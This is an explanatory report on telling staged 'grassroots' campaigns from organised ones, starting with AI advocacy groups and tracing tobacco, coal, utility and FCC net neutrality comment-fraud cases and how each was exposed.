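# Detecting manufactured grassroots sentiment in public debates over AI risk

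## What separates a staged campaign from an organised one

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look like independent public support. In the debate over artificial intelligence, critics of the industry accuse companies of buying enthusiasm for AI, and the industry's defenders accuse wealthy donors of buying fear of it.

Two events of February 2026 show why such charges are hard to judge. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported that Build American AI, a group with ties to a pro-industry political committee, said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". The news site Transformer then examined advertising records, and its *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* put the cost of the ads that appear to have gathered most of those names at between $500,000 and $600,000. In the same month, around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI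 and other technology companies in London. PauseAI UK, which co-organised the march, called it the largest protest to focus only on the risks of AI. PauseAI also has outside funding, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose 2023 open letter inspired the movement's name.

Both the list and the march had financial backing, and nobody has shown that the people in either were invented. The two differ in how much each organiser asked of its supporters and how it then described them.

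Grassroots activity is political activity by ordinary people acting on views they hold, whether or not someone helps them organise. Grassroots lobbying means paying to persuade members of the public to contact officials, instead of lobbying the officials directly. It is a large, legal industry. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the American consultants who sell this service and found that their clients included 40 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An average consultancy's leading campaign aimed to recruit more than 750,000 people. Grassroots lobbying becomes astroturfing when the organiser deceives people by hiding the sponsor, inventing participants, or misstating what real participants agreed to.

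AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass first laid in the Astrodome in Houston. Barry Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* traces the political use of the word to the Washington Post of 7 August 1985, in which Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas dismissed a large number of cards and letters about insurance as "generated mail". Bentsen joked that anyone from Texas could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. The practice is older than the name. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* reports that President Nixon had campaign staff send him falsified telegrams of support.

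Bentsen was complaining that somebody had prompted these people to write. Prompting is a poor test of sincerity, as the senator's own mail shows. In 1986 the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade body, ran newspaper advertisements with clip-out coupons opposing higher taxes on liquor. Bentsen's office received 190 of the coupons, and by his account the senders had altered about a third to support the tax increase. These people used an industry's script to say what they thought. Presumably most of those who left the wording alone meant it as well.

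### Three forms of deception

Scholars have tried to define astroturfing more precisely, but their definitions differ. Walker lists three common senses of the word. In the first, organisers use incentives or threats to recruit people. In the second, they commit fraud, either by attributing claims to people who never made them or by recruiting people who do not believe or understand what they are saying. In the third, an elite sponsor poses as a broad movement.

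*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) studies the South Korean secret service's covert campaign during a presidential election. It defines astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". Lock and Seele describe corporate lobbyists who sponsor an interest group that pretends to be a grassroots movement. The website CoalSwarm quotes a definition from the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that depends on whether the recruited activists were uninformed or were deceived by the recruiter.

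Each definition suits the cases it was written for. Keller and colleagues' definition fits government agents posing as voters but leaves out a coalition of real parents who do not know who is funding it. Lock and Seele's fits sham interest groups but misses forged letters. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature and built a matrix to accommodate the variety.

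A staged campaign can mislead its audience about who is behind it, who is taking part, or how much the participants care. A *hidden sponsor* pays for or directs a campaign while staying concealed from its audience or its participants, often through a *front group*, an organisation that presents itself as independent but answers to an interest it does not name. An *invented participant* is a supporter who does not exist, or a real person whose name somebody used without consent. Online, the usual device is the *sockpuppet*, an account that someone runs under a false identity. *Overstated commitment* means presenting a weak act by a real person, such as a click on an advertisement, as strong political support.

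A campaign may hide its sponsor, fake its supporters or exaggerate their involvement, and it can do one without the others. A secret sponsor can recruit thousands of sincere people. A campaign that names its sponsor on every page can still add dead people's names to its petition. A group with published accounts and real members can present its mailing list as a body of committed activists. Evidence of one deception is therefore not evidence of the others, though it is a fair reason to look for them.

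This scheme has no separate category for the incentives Walker discusses. Most advocacy groups offer people incentives to take part, and Walker concludes that consultants generally use them in much the same way. An incentive becomes deceptive when the organiser conceals it.

### What does not make support fake

Outside funding does not distinguish a staged campaign from an organised one, because grassroots organisations of all types tend to need outside patrons, as Walker points out. PauseAI tells prospective donors that their gifts pay for volunteer stipends, small project grants, travel to events and online advertising. This openness is useful because it lets a sceptic decide how far to discount the movement.

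Professional organisers and shared scripts don't make a campaign staged, since genuine campaigns also need someone to do practical work such as booking a hall. Walker remarks that many of the book's readers will have signed a form letter at an organisation's suggestion and strongly agreed with it.

Coordination is better evidence that a campaign is organised than that it is fake. Accounts are coordinated when their posts, shares or timing are too similar to be explained by chance. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, place group behaviour on a spectrum from unrelated users to centrally directed campaigns. Real movements fall in the middle because their members take cues from one another. For comparison, the researchers used a German campaign under the hashtag #allesindenArm, in which influencers and ordinary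 users urged others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some participants coordinated openly, and the researchers judged the campaign genuine. Both this campaign and the staged ones involved some coordination, but the method could distinguish them by its amount and timing.

Walker's deeper worry about paid mobilisation is that the people it recruits don't resemble the public, even when all of them are sincere. Consultants approach those most likely to say yes: existing activists, strong partisans, likely voters and the college-educated. Walker suggests that sod is a better metaphor than artificial turf, since the consultant moves living grass from one place and hopes it will root in another. The skew affects honest campaigns as much as dishonest ones, and disclosing who funds them won't correct it.

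### The accusation, premise by premise

Walker calls "astroturf" a political Rorschach test, a label people apply to their opponents to discredit them. The usual charge has more structure than that suggests. Written out, it goes:

1. An interested party paid for the campaign.
2. It hid the payment.
3. Without the payment the sentiment would not exist.
4. So the sentiment is manufactured.

Walker's opening case is a good test of this distinction. In 2010 the US Department of Education proposed to cut off federal student aid to for-profit colleges whose graduates carried too much debt for their likely earnings. A group named Students for Academic Choice gathered about 32,000 signatures against the rule. One of its leaders, Dawn Connor, was training as a veterinary technician at a for-profit college in Wisconsin and went to Washington to lobby. The group was formed at a lobbying day held by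 the Career College Association, the colleges' trade body, which also supplied the group's website and initial resources.

Showing that an interested party paid for a campaign requires *attribution*, which means establishing who ran or funded it. The evidence can be contracts, bank records, official filings, internal memos, or an insider willing to talk. Identical wording and convenient timing are not enough, because they are equally consistent with volunteers sharing a template. The evidence for the student group is good, because Connor acknowledged that the idea had come from representatives of the schools.

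Proving concealment requires a different kind of evidence. Investigators have to compare what the sponsor knew with what the audience and the participants were told, using web pages, press releases and recruitment emails. Concealment can be partial. Students for Academic Choice described itself as an association of "proud students and graduates", and Walker describes its efforts to pass as an independent uprising, yet Connor openly called the trade body the group's "grandfather".

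In the United States, how much outsiders can learn about a campaign's donors depends largely on its legal form. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A *501(c)(4)* is an advocacy nonprofit that generally need not name its donors publicly, which is why people call its spending "dark money". Both camps in the AI debate use the two together. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI as a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, has ties to three super PACs and received $20 million from the AI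 company Anthropic. Transformer found in election filings that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, but anyone who gave to the nonprofit directly can remain anonymous. Donor secrecy is only half of astroturfing. The other half is passing a campaign off as the public's own, which a nonprofit does not do merely by buying an advertisement in its own name.

The claim that the sentiment would not exist without the payment is the hardest to prove, because nobody observed what would have happened otherwise. It also fails to distinguish three things that money might create: an organisation, an act and an opinion. The trade body's money almost certainly created Students for Academic Choice. It probably prompted many of the signatures, since Walker writes that many people in sponsored campaigns would not have thought of the issue as their concern until someone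 asked. But the students had their own reason, independent of the trade body, to fear losing the loans that paid for their courses. Walker quotes the economists Lyon and Maxwell, who consider it typical for a firm to covertly pay a group that already shares its views to lobby when the group would otherwise have stayed quiet.

Good evidence that a campaign created the opinion it displays would be a survey taken before and after the campaign, ideally with a similar population that the campaign never reached. The survey should use a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so that volunteers cannot skew the results. Accusers seldom have such evidence. A leaked memo in which a consultant boasts of creating an outcry is weaker than it looks, because consultants have clients to impress. Campaigns also tend to recruit people who are already receptive,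 so those who sign are disproportionately people who agreed beforehand. This is evidence against the claim that the campaign created their opinion, but it also weakens a sponsor's claim that the signatures measure public opinion.

Even if an accuser establishes all of this, the conclusion that the sentiment is "manufactured" is still ambiguous. It can mean that somebody caused the sentiment or that nobody really holds it. Every successful advertisement causes opinions, and people persuaded by an honest one really hold those opinions. To show that participants don't really hold a sentiment, someone has to ask them, by telephoning a sample of the signatories to find out whether they remember signing, what they thought they were supporting, and whether they still support it.

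To establish astroturfing, an accuser may only need to show that an interested party secretly paid for what looked like a spontaneous movement, not that the participants were insincere. Many accusers overreach by calling real people fake when the evidence concerns only their sponsor.

### Why a staged origin does not make the message false

A letter to a legislator contains two claims. One is its argument, such as that a rule will cost students their loans. The other, usually implicit, is that a constituent cares enough about the issue to write. Staging undermines the implicit claim, sometimes completely, but doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. The effect of the 2010 rule on student aid depended on the text of the rule. Similarly, who paid for a leaflet has no bearing on whether a data centre will raise local electricity bills.

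As Schoch and colleagues define them, the accounts they study deceive people about who is speaking and why, and may or may not also spread falsehoods. This deception is harmful because readers who know that a speaker has a financial interest can check the argument more carefully, and concealment removes that reason to check. The remedy is to check anyway, giving a warning about AI from a hidden donor the same scrutiny as a promise about AI from a hidden company, since either could be correct.

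### Five hypothetical cases

If a foundation pays for a protest's coaches, placards and organiser, the organisers say so on their website, and the marchers come because they agree with the cause, the protest is still grassroots activity. Walker describes a real rally in support of a television network that a cable company was dropping. A public affairs firm offered participants $20 an hour to appear as "Citizens for Access to the Arts" and told them not to discuss their pay with the press. Both events had a funder, but the rally depended on participants keeping the funding quiet.

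A woman receives a form letter from a trade association, agrees with it, signs it and sends it to her representative. She is a real person expressing a view she holds, and the association has done ordinary grassroots lobbying. If the association later counts her among its "activists", it begins to overstate her commitment, though her letter is still good evidence of a mild preference.

A popular video-maker posts a clip praising AI tools and labels it "advertisement" but doesn't say who paid. The sponsor is hidden, but viewers can tell from the label that the praise is not independent, so the single post falls short of astroturfing. Forty such posts from forty video-makers, all paid for by one sponsor, are more troubling. Viewers may think many advertisers are behind them, and that impression of breadth is false even though every label is accurate.

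A network of automated accounts might repeat an opinion that a sound survey has shown most of the country holds. This is still astroturfing because the participants are invented, and the opinion's popularity does not excuse the fake accounts. But it would be wrong to conclude that the opinion is fake too, since people would still hold it if every account were deleted.

In the last case, a coalition of real charities campaigns for a bill its members believe in, unaware that a company with a stake in the bill set up the coalition and funds it. Only the sponsor is astroturfing, and the charities are among the people it deceived. In a similar real case, organisers who had endorsed a child-safety coalition told reporters that they had seen no sign of OpenAI's role in founding and funding it, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. Yet OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed in California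 in January, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" with the coalition's name, so a sponsor's appearance in public records does not guarantee that the coalition's supporters know about it.

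## Hidden sponsors in tobacco and energy campaigns

American cigarette, coal and electricity companies carried out some of the best-documented astroturfing. Courts, legislators and reporters made many of the companies' private papers public, so researchers can trace the money from the sponsor's budget to the person who signed a letter or wore a T-shirt.

### Smokers and scientists for Philip Morris

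According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the cigarette maker Philip Morris paid $85,000 in the 1980s for a campaign of full-page newspaper advertisements against a proposed smoking ban on New York commuter trains. The ads ran in the name of a transport union and did not mention the company. Newsday and the trade magazine Advertising Age denounced the tactic.

In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller used Philip Morris's money to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which it presented as an independent body of individual smokers defending their freedoms. Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, which quotes extensively from Philip Morris's internal papers, describes a recruiting drive that cost millions of dollars and used newspaper ads, paid canvassers, telemarketers and a free telephone line. SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers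 Alliance*, a wiki page hostile to the campaign, adds that the firm supplied letters to be sent to federal agencies.

The Alliance's stated mission was to "empower" smokers. This privately worried the industry, which had seen polls showing that 70 per cent of adult smokers wished they could stop. "We don't want to 'empower' them to the point that they'll quit," one strategist wrote. Members who joined to defend a personal choice would probably have wanted to know that the sponsor did not want them to quit.

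The Alliance claimed three million members. The financial writer Andrew Tobias, in *Those Lovable Tobacco Execs*, quotes a correspondent who compared that claim with the group's accounts. Philip Morris gave $42 million between 1993 and 1996, while members paid $74,000 in dues. At $10 a year, that is at most 7,400 paying members. These figures are third-hand, and the dues may cover a shorter period than the donations. But even if the $74,000 came in during a single year, it was less than 1 per cent of Philip Morris's average annual contribution. The three million could still have been real people if the Alliance counted everyone who had signed a canvasser's form, but then it was overstating their commitment as well as hiding its sponsor.

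Some of the anger the Alliance organised was genuine. When California banned smoking in bars in January 1998, tavern owners complained of lost business, customers defied the law and people demonstrated across the state. The Los Angeles Times' *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* (1998) reported that the Alliance was helping to run the revolt, which had looked spontaneous. Philip Morris announced in 1999 that it would stop funding the group, after the Alliance filed an ethics complaint against Senator John McCain. The research site TobaccoTactics counts at least 26 countries where the industry has created or planned smokers' rights groups since 1979.

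Burson-Marsteller's role in the Alliance attracted publicity so early that Philip Morris chose a different firm, APCO Associates, for its next project. The US Environmental Protection Agency had just linked secondhand smoke to cancer, and company strategists believed they could destroy the agency's credibility only by enlisting its other enemies. APCO therefore created The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) to campaign against "junk science" in general and to associate tobacco with more respectable interests.

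Rampton and Stauber reconstruct the launch from memos between APCO and Philip Morris, which paid the firm $37,500 a month plus expenses. APCO planned to raise money from other companies, partly to conceal how much came from Philip Morris, and budgeted $5,000 a month for a spokesman, the former New Mexico governor Garrey Carruthers. It kept the launch away from Washington and New York to "avoid cynical reporters from major media". A Philip Morris press manager supplied a list of friendly journalists elsewhere but left the calls to others so that nobody would trace them to the company.

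Carruthers toured cities including San Diego, Dallas and Denver in December 1993. Press releases described the coalition as a "grassroots-based" watchdog group of scientists and representatives of universities, independent organisations and industry. When a Denver radio station asked who was paying, Carruthers answered that the group didn't want to be a crusader for any single industry. Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for the coalition in 1994.

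Philip Morris had also planned how to handle questions about its role. It would not deny being a sponsor, but it would refuse to say how much it gave and would refer callers to a toll-free number that an APCO employee answered. Exxon, 3M, General Motors and others supported the coalition too, so a reporter who looked into it could have taken Philip Morris for one backer among many. The company concealed that it had created the coalition and was its main funder.

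Part of the method became public after an APCO vice-president boasted to a conference of lobbyists in February 1994 about how the firm set up front groups. A New York Times reporter used the remarks in an article two years later. APCO soon handed the coalition to another lobbying firm. A fuller account became possible after American states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s, which led to the release of millions of pages of internal documents. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) keeps them in a public archive, and two of its researchers, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, published a peer-reviewed study of the "sound science" campaign in November 2001.

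UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises Ong and Glantz's finding that Philip Morris hired firms to help form a coalition that would look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. The company also promoted rules called "Good Epidemiology Practices", which would have set the threshold for recognising a health risk above the level scientists had measured for secondhand smoke. Between 1994 and 2000, seemingly independent seminars covered these rules in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, and the documents connected Philip Morris to all of them. Ong and Glantz wrote that the movement for stricter standards was "not simply an indigenous effort from within the profession", which allows that some of the demand was sincere.

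### A coal campaign that lasted six months

Coal and electricity companies had tried a similar disguise in 1991. The National Coal Association, the Western Fuels Association and the Edison Electric Institute created the Information Council for the Environment and spent $510,000 on test campaigns between February and August. They chose the initials ICE before the full name. Focus groups trusted scientists more than politicians or activists, so the organisers picked a name that sounded technical and did not mention coal.

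The first aim on the council's internal list was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Pollsters identified promising audiences for radio advertisements, including older, less-educated men and younger women on low incomes. In a Minneapolis newspaper ad, the council asked why the city was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer, although Minneapolis had warmed by at least a degree during the century. Three academic scientists lent their names to an advisory panel, and a public relations firm arranged interviews for them.

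Many of the ads included a form for requesting more information, and the firm compiled the replies into a mailing list of sympathetic citizens. Those readers might in time have become a membership like the smokers', but the campaign collapsed first because environmental activists passed its internal memos to the press. One of the scientists, Patrick Michaels, then broke with it and complained of its "blatant dishonesty". The scientists' doubts about global warming did not depend on the council, however, since they kept voicing them after it had gone and joined similar organisations.

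### Forged letters to Congress

In June 2009 the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association whose funders included Peabody and Arch Coal, tried to influence the vote through its main grassroots consultant, the Hawthorn Group. Hawthorn hired Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that specialised in producing letters from community groups. Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner's Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reported that the contract was verbal and that Hawthorn named seven Democratic targets in an email headed "Ready to Rumble".

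The record of a congressional hearing that October, the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), shows how the work was delegated. Coal companies paid Hawthorn nearly $3 million in the first half of 2009. Bonner was to receive $43,500 of this for letters from veterans', minority and older people's organisations, and gave the work to temporary staff. On 12 June, his first day, one of them forged five letters from the Charlottesville, Virginia, branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

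The temp also wrote a letter for Creciendo Juntos, a network concerned with the local Hispanic community, and signed it "Marisse K. Acevado". The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Forged PR Firm Letters Faked Grass Roots Lobby Against Climate Bill* (2009), which excerpts the Charlottesville Daily Progress, notes that neither the person nor her job existed. Another letter purported to come from a closed branch of the American Association of University Women. It carried a past president's home address and the name of the branch's historian, who had died before the bill came up.

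Bonner found the forgeries through its own checks on 22 or 23 June and dismissed the employee. The coal coalition knew by the evening of the 24th. Its president, Steve Miller, testified that he heard the next morning and had Hawthorn tell Bonner to notify the members of Congress at once. Miller didn't tell the coalition's lobbyists, who were at work on Capitol Hill. When the House passed the bill on 26 June, nobody had warned the three members who had received forged letters. Bonner's staff spoke to two of their offices on 13 July and seem never to have contacted the third.

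Bonner admitted the forgery to Creciendo Juntos, and a member of its executive committee wrote to Representative Tom Perriello, who had received the letter. Perriello's staff then noticed similar wording in other letters in their files and found the five forged in the NAACP's name. The Daily Progress published the story on 31 July. The NAACP's Washington office learned of the forgeries from journalists that day, and the university women's national office found out in August from a Google search. Roll Call's *Investigators Find Another Forged Climate Change Letter* (2009) put the total at at least 14 forged letters by September.

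It is hard to tell whether the letters changed any votes. Perriello supported the bill. The environmental group Appalachian Voices pointed out that the other two recipients, Chris Carney and Kathy Dahlkemper, opposed it. But all three represented swing districts and had many other reasons to be cautious.

The genuine letters deserve as much attention as the forged ones, because some of the organisations that signed them may have been misled about the cost of the legislation. Bonner delivered 58 letters in all, and lawyers for the coal coalition accepted 44 as authentic. The committee also obtained the talking points Bonner had prepared for its callers, which included asking people what would happen if their electricity bill doubled. The committee's chairman, Edward Markey, said official estimates put the cost of the legislation at less than a postage stamp a day. Jack Bonner, the firm's founder,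 could not say whether callers had used the line, and pointed out that the letters mentioned only rising costs.

Bonner called the episode the work of one rogue employee. Markey blamed a lack of supervision, and the facts support him, because five letters from one branch on a newcomer's first day should have prompted someone to call and check. None of the penalties described at the hearing came from the government. The coalition refused to pay Bonner and reprimanded and fined three of its own executives, including Miller. Bonner referred the employee to the US Attorney's Office and promised to call every signatory before sending future letters.

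### A hired audience in New Orleans

Hawthorn appears again eight years later. Entergy New Orleans, the city's monopoly electricity supplier, needed approval from the City Council, its regulator, to build a $210 million power plant. *Entergy investigators*, by The Lens, the local newsroom that broke the story, describes what the council's investigators learned.

Entergy began by looking for real supporters. In 2016 it and its contractors wrote public meeting speeches for particular characters, such as "a single mother of three" and a resident displaced by Hurricane Katrina, and then tried to find people who fitted them. The company also planned to seek help from nonprofits it had funded. It had little success, and a public affairs manager told the investigators that "most people didn't want to come."

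In 2017 Entergy turned to Hawthorn. By August the two companies were discussing "cut-outs", which Hawthorn's chairman described as front groups that would conceal Entergy's involvement. Two weeks before a hearing in October, Entergy's chief executive, Charles Rice, texted to ask how many people Hawthorn could supply. The answer was 50, plus 10 speakers. Rice offered to pay for more, and within hours he had agreed to 75 people and 10 speakers in matching T-shirts, which raised the price from $23,000 to $29,000.

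Hawthorn passed the job to Crowds on Demand, a Californian company that paid people, some of them professional actors, between $60 and $200 to attend hearings in October 2017 and February 2018. Participants said the recruiters had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to tell the press about their pay, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The crowd may also have taken seats from residents. Opponents of the plant sued the council, claiming that citizens had been unable to get into the hearings. The council approved the plant in March by six votes to one.

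Entergy executives had heard allegations of paid support by 23 October 2017, a week after the first hearing, but the company accepted its contractor's denial without question. The Lens published its story in May 2018, and the council voted unanimously on 24 May to commission an investigation, as New Orleans City Council's *Council Utility Chair Conveys Demand for Documents* (2018) records. Entergy blamed Hawthorn after its own inquiry, according to The Lens' *Entergy acknowledges astroturfing campaign for power plant*. The council's investigators then obtained about 1,200 documents that Entergy had withheld, and concluded at the end of October that the company "knew or should have known" about the payments.

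Entergy denied knowing that people were being paid. The Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty* quotes an executive who said that Hawthorn had given written assurance that nobody was being paid, and that the investigators had left this out. Rice's messages don't settle whether Entergy knew, since they cover numbers and prices but not wages. But the last 25 people added $6,000 to the bill, or $240 each. A charge that rises with each extra person is hard to reconcile with volunteers, even allowing for T-shirts and transport, so the conclusion that Entergy "should have known" is a modest one.

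New Orleans City Council's *Council Announces $5M Fine and Penalty Procedure for Entergy* (2018) described the fine as the largest single penalty in the council's history and opened 30 days of public comment on it. Bloomberg Law's *Entergy New Orleans Fined $5 Million in Paid Actors Scandal* (2018) reported that the company also had to pay for the investigation and give its executives ethics training, and that it could not recover the fine or the investigation costs from customers. The fine was about 170 times the price of the October crowd, but less than a quarter of the $23 million profit that The Lens calculated Entergy would make from the plant.

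### Real members and invented ones

The smokers' alliance and the science coalition had real supporters, many of whom had their own reasons to object to regulation. Smokers disliked being sent outside, and chemical companies disliked the Environmental Protection Agency. A legislator who learned about the funding in 1998 would have been right to distrust the claim of three million members, but some voters did object to the ban.

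The forged letters attributed views to organisations that had not expressed them. The NAACP supported much of the climate bill, and the university women's group did not campaign on energy. The 44 authentic letters from the same mailing still count as evidence of opinion, though a careful reader would want to know what the callers had said.

The New Orleans case falls somewhere between the two. The people in T-shirts were real and had agreed to come, so they were not invented participants in the strict sense, and some may have favoured the plant. But Entergy invented their roles before finding people to fill them, and the audience could not tell a hired speaker from a sincere supporter.

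### How the campaigns came to light

The ways in which outsiders uncovered these campaigns differed in speed and in what they could prove.

| Route | Campaign | What it established | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation documents | The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition | The sponsor, the budget and the plan to conceal both | Eight years from launch to peer-reviewed study |
| Leaked memos | Information Council for the Environment | The sponsors, their aims and their target audiences | Months |
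| Contact with supposed signatories | Bonner letters | That the named groups had not written | Seven weeks from first forgery to newspaper report |
| Local reporters | Entergy hearings | That people in the audience were paid | About seven months from the first hearing |
| Official inquiries | Bonner letters and Entergy hearings | Who hired whom, and who knew what when | A further three months for Bonner and nearly six for Entergy |

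Contacting the supposed signatory is the easiest of these methods, gives the clearest answer, and requires no theory about who is behind the campaign. Yet no recipient of the forged letters did this in 2009. Bonner's staff found the forgeries and told one of the victims, who told Congress. Perriello's office had held the other letters for weeks without suspecting them, and searched its files only after it had a known forgery for comparison. Contacting signatories could not have exposed the smokers' alliance, because its members would have confirmed that they had joined.

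Two of the cases began with reporters and leaked memos, but tracing a campaign to the top of the chain usually required someone with the power to demand documents. Perriello described six or seven layers between the people who start a campaign and the person who forges the letter. People at each layer can truthfully say that they gave no improper order. A local reporter could find the actors, but it took a regulator that could impose a fine to obtain Rice's text messages, and even then the company produced only one message from Rice's own phone.

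The table includes only campaigns that were exposed. These five cases show how hidden sponsors have been detected, but not how often, because nobody knows how many campaigns escaped detection. The times in the table probably understate how long campaigns usually stay hidden, since it leaves out any that are still secret.

The Bonner case suggests that campaigns with a hidden sponsor but willing members are the most likely to escape detection. If the temporary employee had not forged letters, the firm would have delivered only authentic ones, no community group would have complained, and Congress would have had little reason to ask who paid for them. The forgeries led the committee to examine the millions of dollars the coal coalition spent on grassroots campaigning. Crude fabrication gets caught partly because its victims have a reason to object. Campaigns with willing members create few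 such victims, so hidden sponsorship is probably more common than its share of the known cases.

These cases do not show that tobacco and energy companies deceive more than other interests do. Courts opened the cigarette companies' files, and hardly any advocacy group or foundation has had its correspondence exposed on that scale. At the 2009 hearing, the senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, complained that opponents of the coal industry used deception too. An activist group called the Yes Men had recently impersonated the US Chamber of Commerce and announced that it had changed its position on the climate bill, and Reuters and other news outlets ran the story.

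## Invented participants in comments to regulators

In 2017, American marketing firms forged millions of public comments on rules proposed by federal agencies, whereas the temporary worker who forged letters about the 2009 climate bill wrote a handful at a time. Agencies take these comments mostly online and rarely check who is writing.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency changing a rule generally has to publish a draft, let any interested person comment on it, and consider the comments before deciding. The Act does not require commenters to identify themselves, so agencies have no duty to verify who they are, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, as quoted in Federal Times (2019). Some agencies accept anonymous comments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadband, asks for a name and a mailing address, but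 it has described an email address as optional.

Officials should weigh the content of a comment, not how many people sent it. An engineer who shows that a rule cannot work as drafted gives the agency information it needs, while the millionth person to say they dislike the rule adds very little. In GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), the auditor Seto Bagdoyan reports that agencies under every administration insist that comments are not a vote. People also decide for themselves whether to comment, so the number of commenters would be a poor measure of public opinion even if every name were genuine.

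Comment counts are still politically useful. Agencies often publish tallies, as BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* points out, and the side with more comments can quote them. That gives lobbies a reason to pay for comments that contain no new argument.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation of them in May 2021. According to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report, the investigation found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake and that the fakes came from both sides of the debate.

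| Origin | Comments | Approximate share of the total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | 39% | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | 35% | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | 7% | Against repeal |
| Not found to be fake | About 4 million | 19% | Both |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. Its internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Law & Crime quotes an email from a broadband executive and former FCC chairman who wanted Pai to have the comments "so he can talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

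The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details for advertisers. The plan was to get about 80 per cent of the comments from people claiming rewards online, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male enhancement product, who would see an invitation to join the campaign beside the offer. The rest would come through ordinary online advertisements. If the firms had followed this plan, the participants would have been real people, although joining a campaign while claiming a reward is weak evidence of a view on telecommunications law.

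Nearly every firm copied names and addresses it already held and, without asking these people, reported that they had agreed to take part. One firm used details that had been stolen in a data breach and posted online. The supposed commenters included Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years. The same campaign sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, so it did not conclude that they had broken New York law. It did find that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Only the contractors responsible for the fraud had to pay. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000, and all three had to change how they run such campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023)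 reported a second round of settlements, in which LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a combined $615,000.

The three firms that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. LCX alone fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the bureau that manages offshore energy. The FCC had approved the repeal of net neutrality rules in December 2017, more than three years before the first settlements, by three votes to two along party lines.

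### Sorting the comments

Well before the attorney general's office published its findings, outsiders had found much of the fraud by examining the comments themselves. The data scientist Jeff Kao described one method on HackerNoon (2017). Kao first removed exact duplicates by computing a short digital fingerprint of each text, which is the same for identical comments. This reduced 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts.

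Many of the remaining texts differed by only a few words, so Kao converted each one into numbers representing the average meaning of its words and grouped comments with similar numbers. In the largest group favouring repeal, 1.3 million comments made the same points in the same order, yet almost no two were identical. A program had taken one template and swapped in synonyms, so that a "policy to take over the web" in one comment became a "policy to control the Internet" in another. This method requires very little writing, since ten phrases with four alternatives each can produce more than a million different letters. Software that searches for matching strings of text would have missed most of these comments.

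Real people can submit identical comments, as they do with any form letter. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* traced the most common comment, which appeared 2.8 million times, to a form on a campaign website that supported net neutrality. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) does not treat even fill-in-the-blanks letters as fake, provided that a real person chose the words and signed their own name.

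The timing of comments is also suggestive. Pew found nine occasions on which more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. The largest batch, of 475,482, consisted almost entirely of variations on the pro-neutrality form letter. People submitting comments individually could not have produced these bursts, but the FCC had invited organisations to upload comments in bulk, and an honest group that had spent a week collecting signatures would produce the same pattern.

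The upload records were more useful than the timestamps because they showed who had sent each batch. BuzzFeed News obtained them and checked large samples of the email addresses using a service that lists known data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94 per cent of the addresses appeared in a single breach, at Modern Business Solutions. The founder of Media Bridge, a political consultancy working for the broadband campaign, had uploaded all the comments in that group, and LCX had supplied the names.

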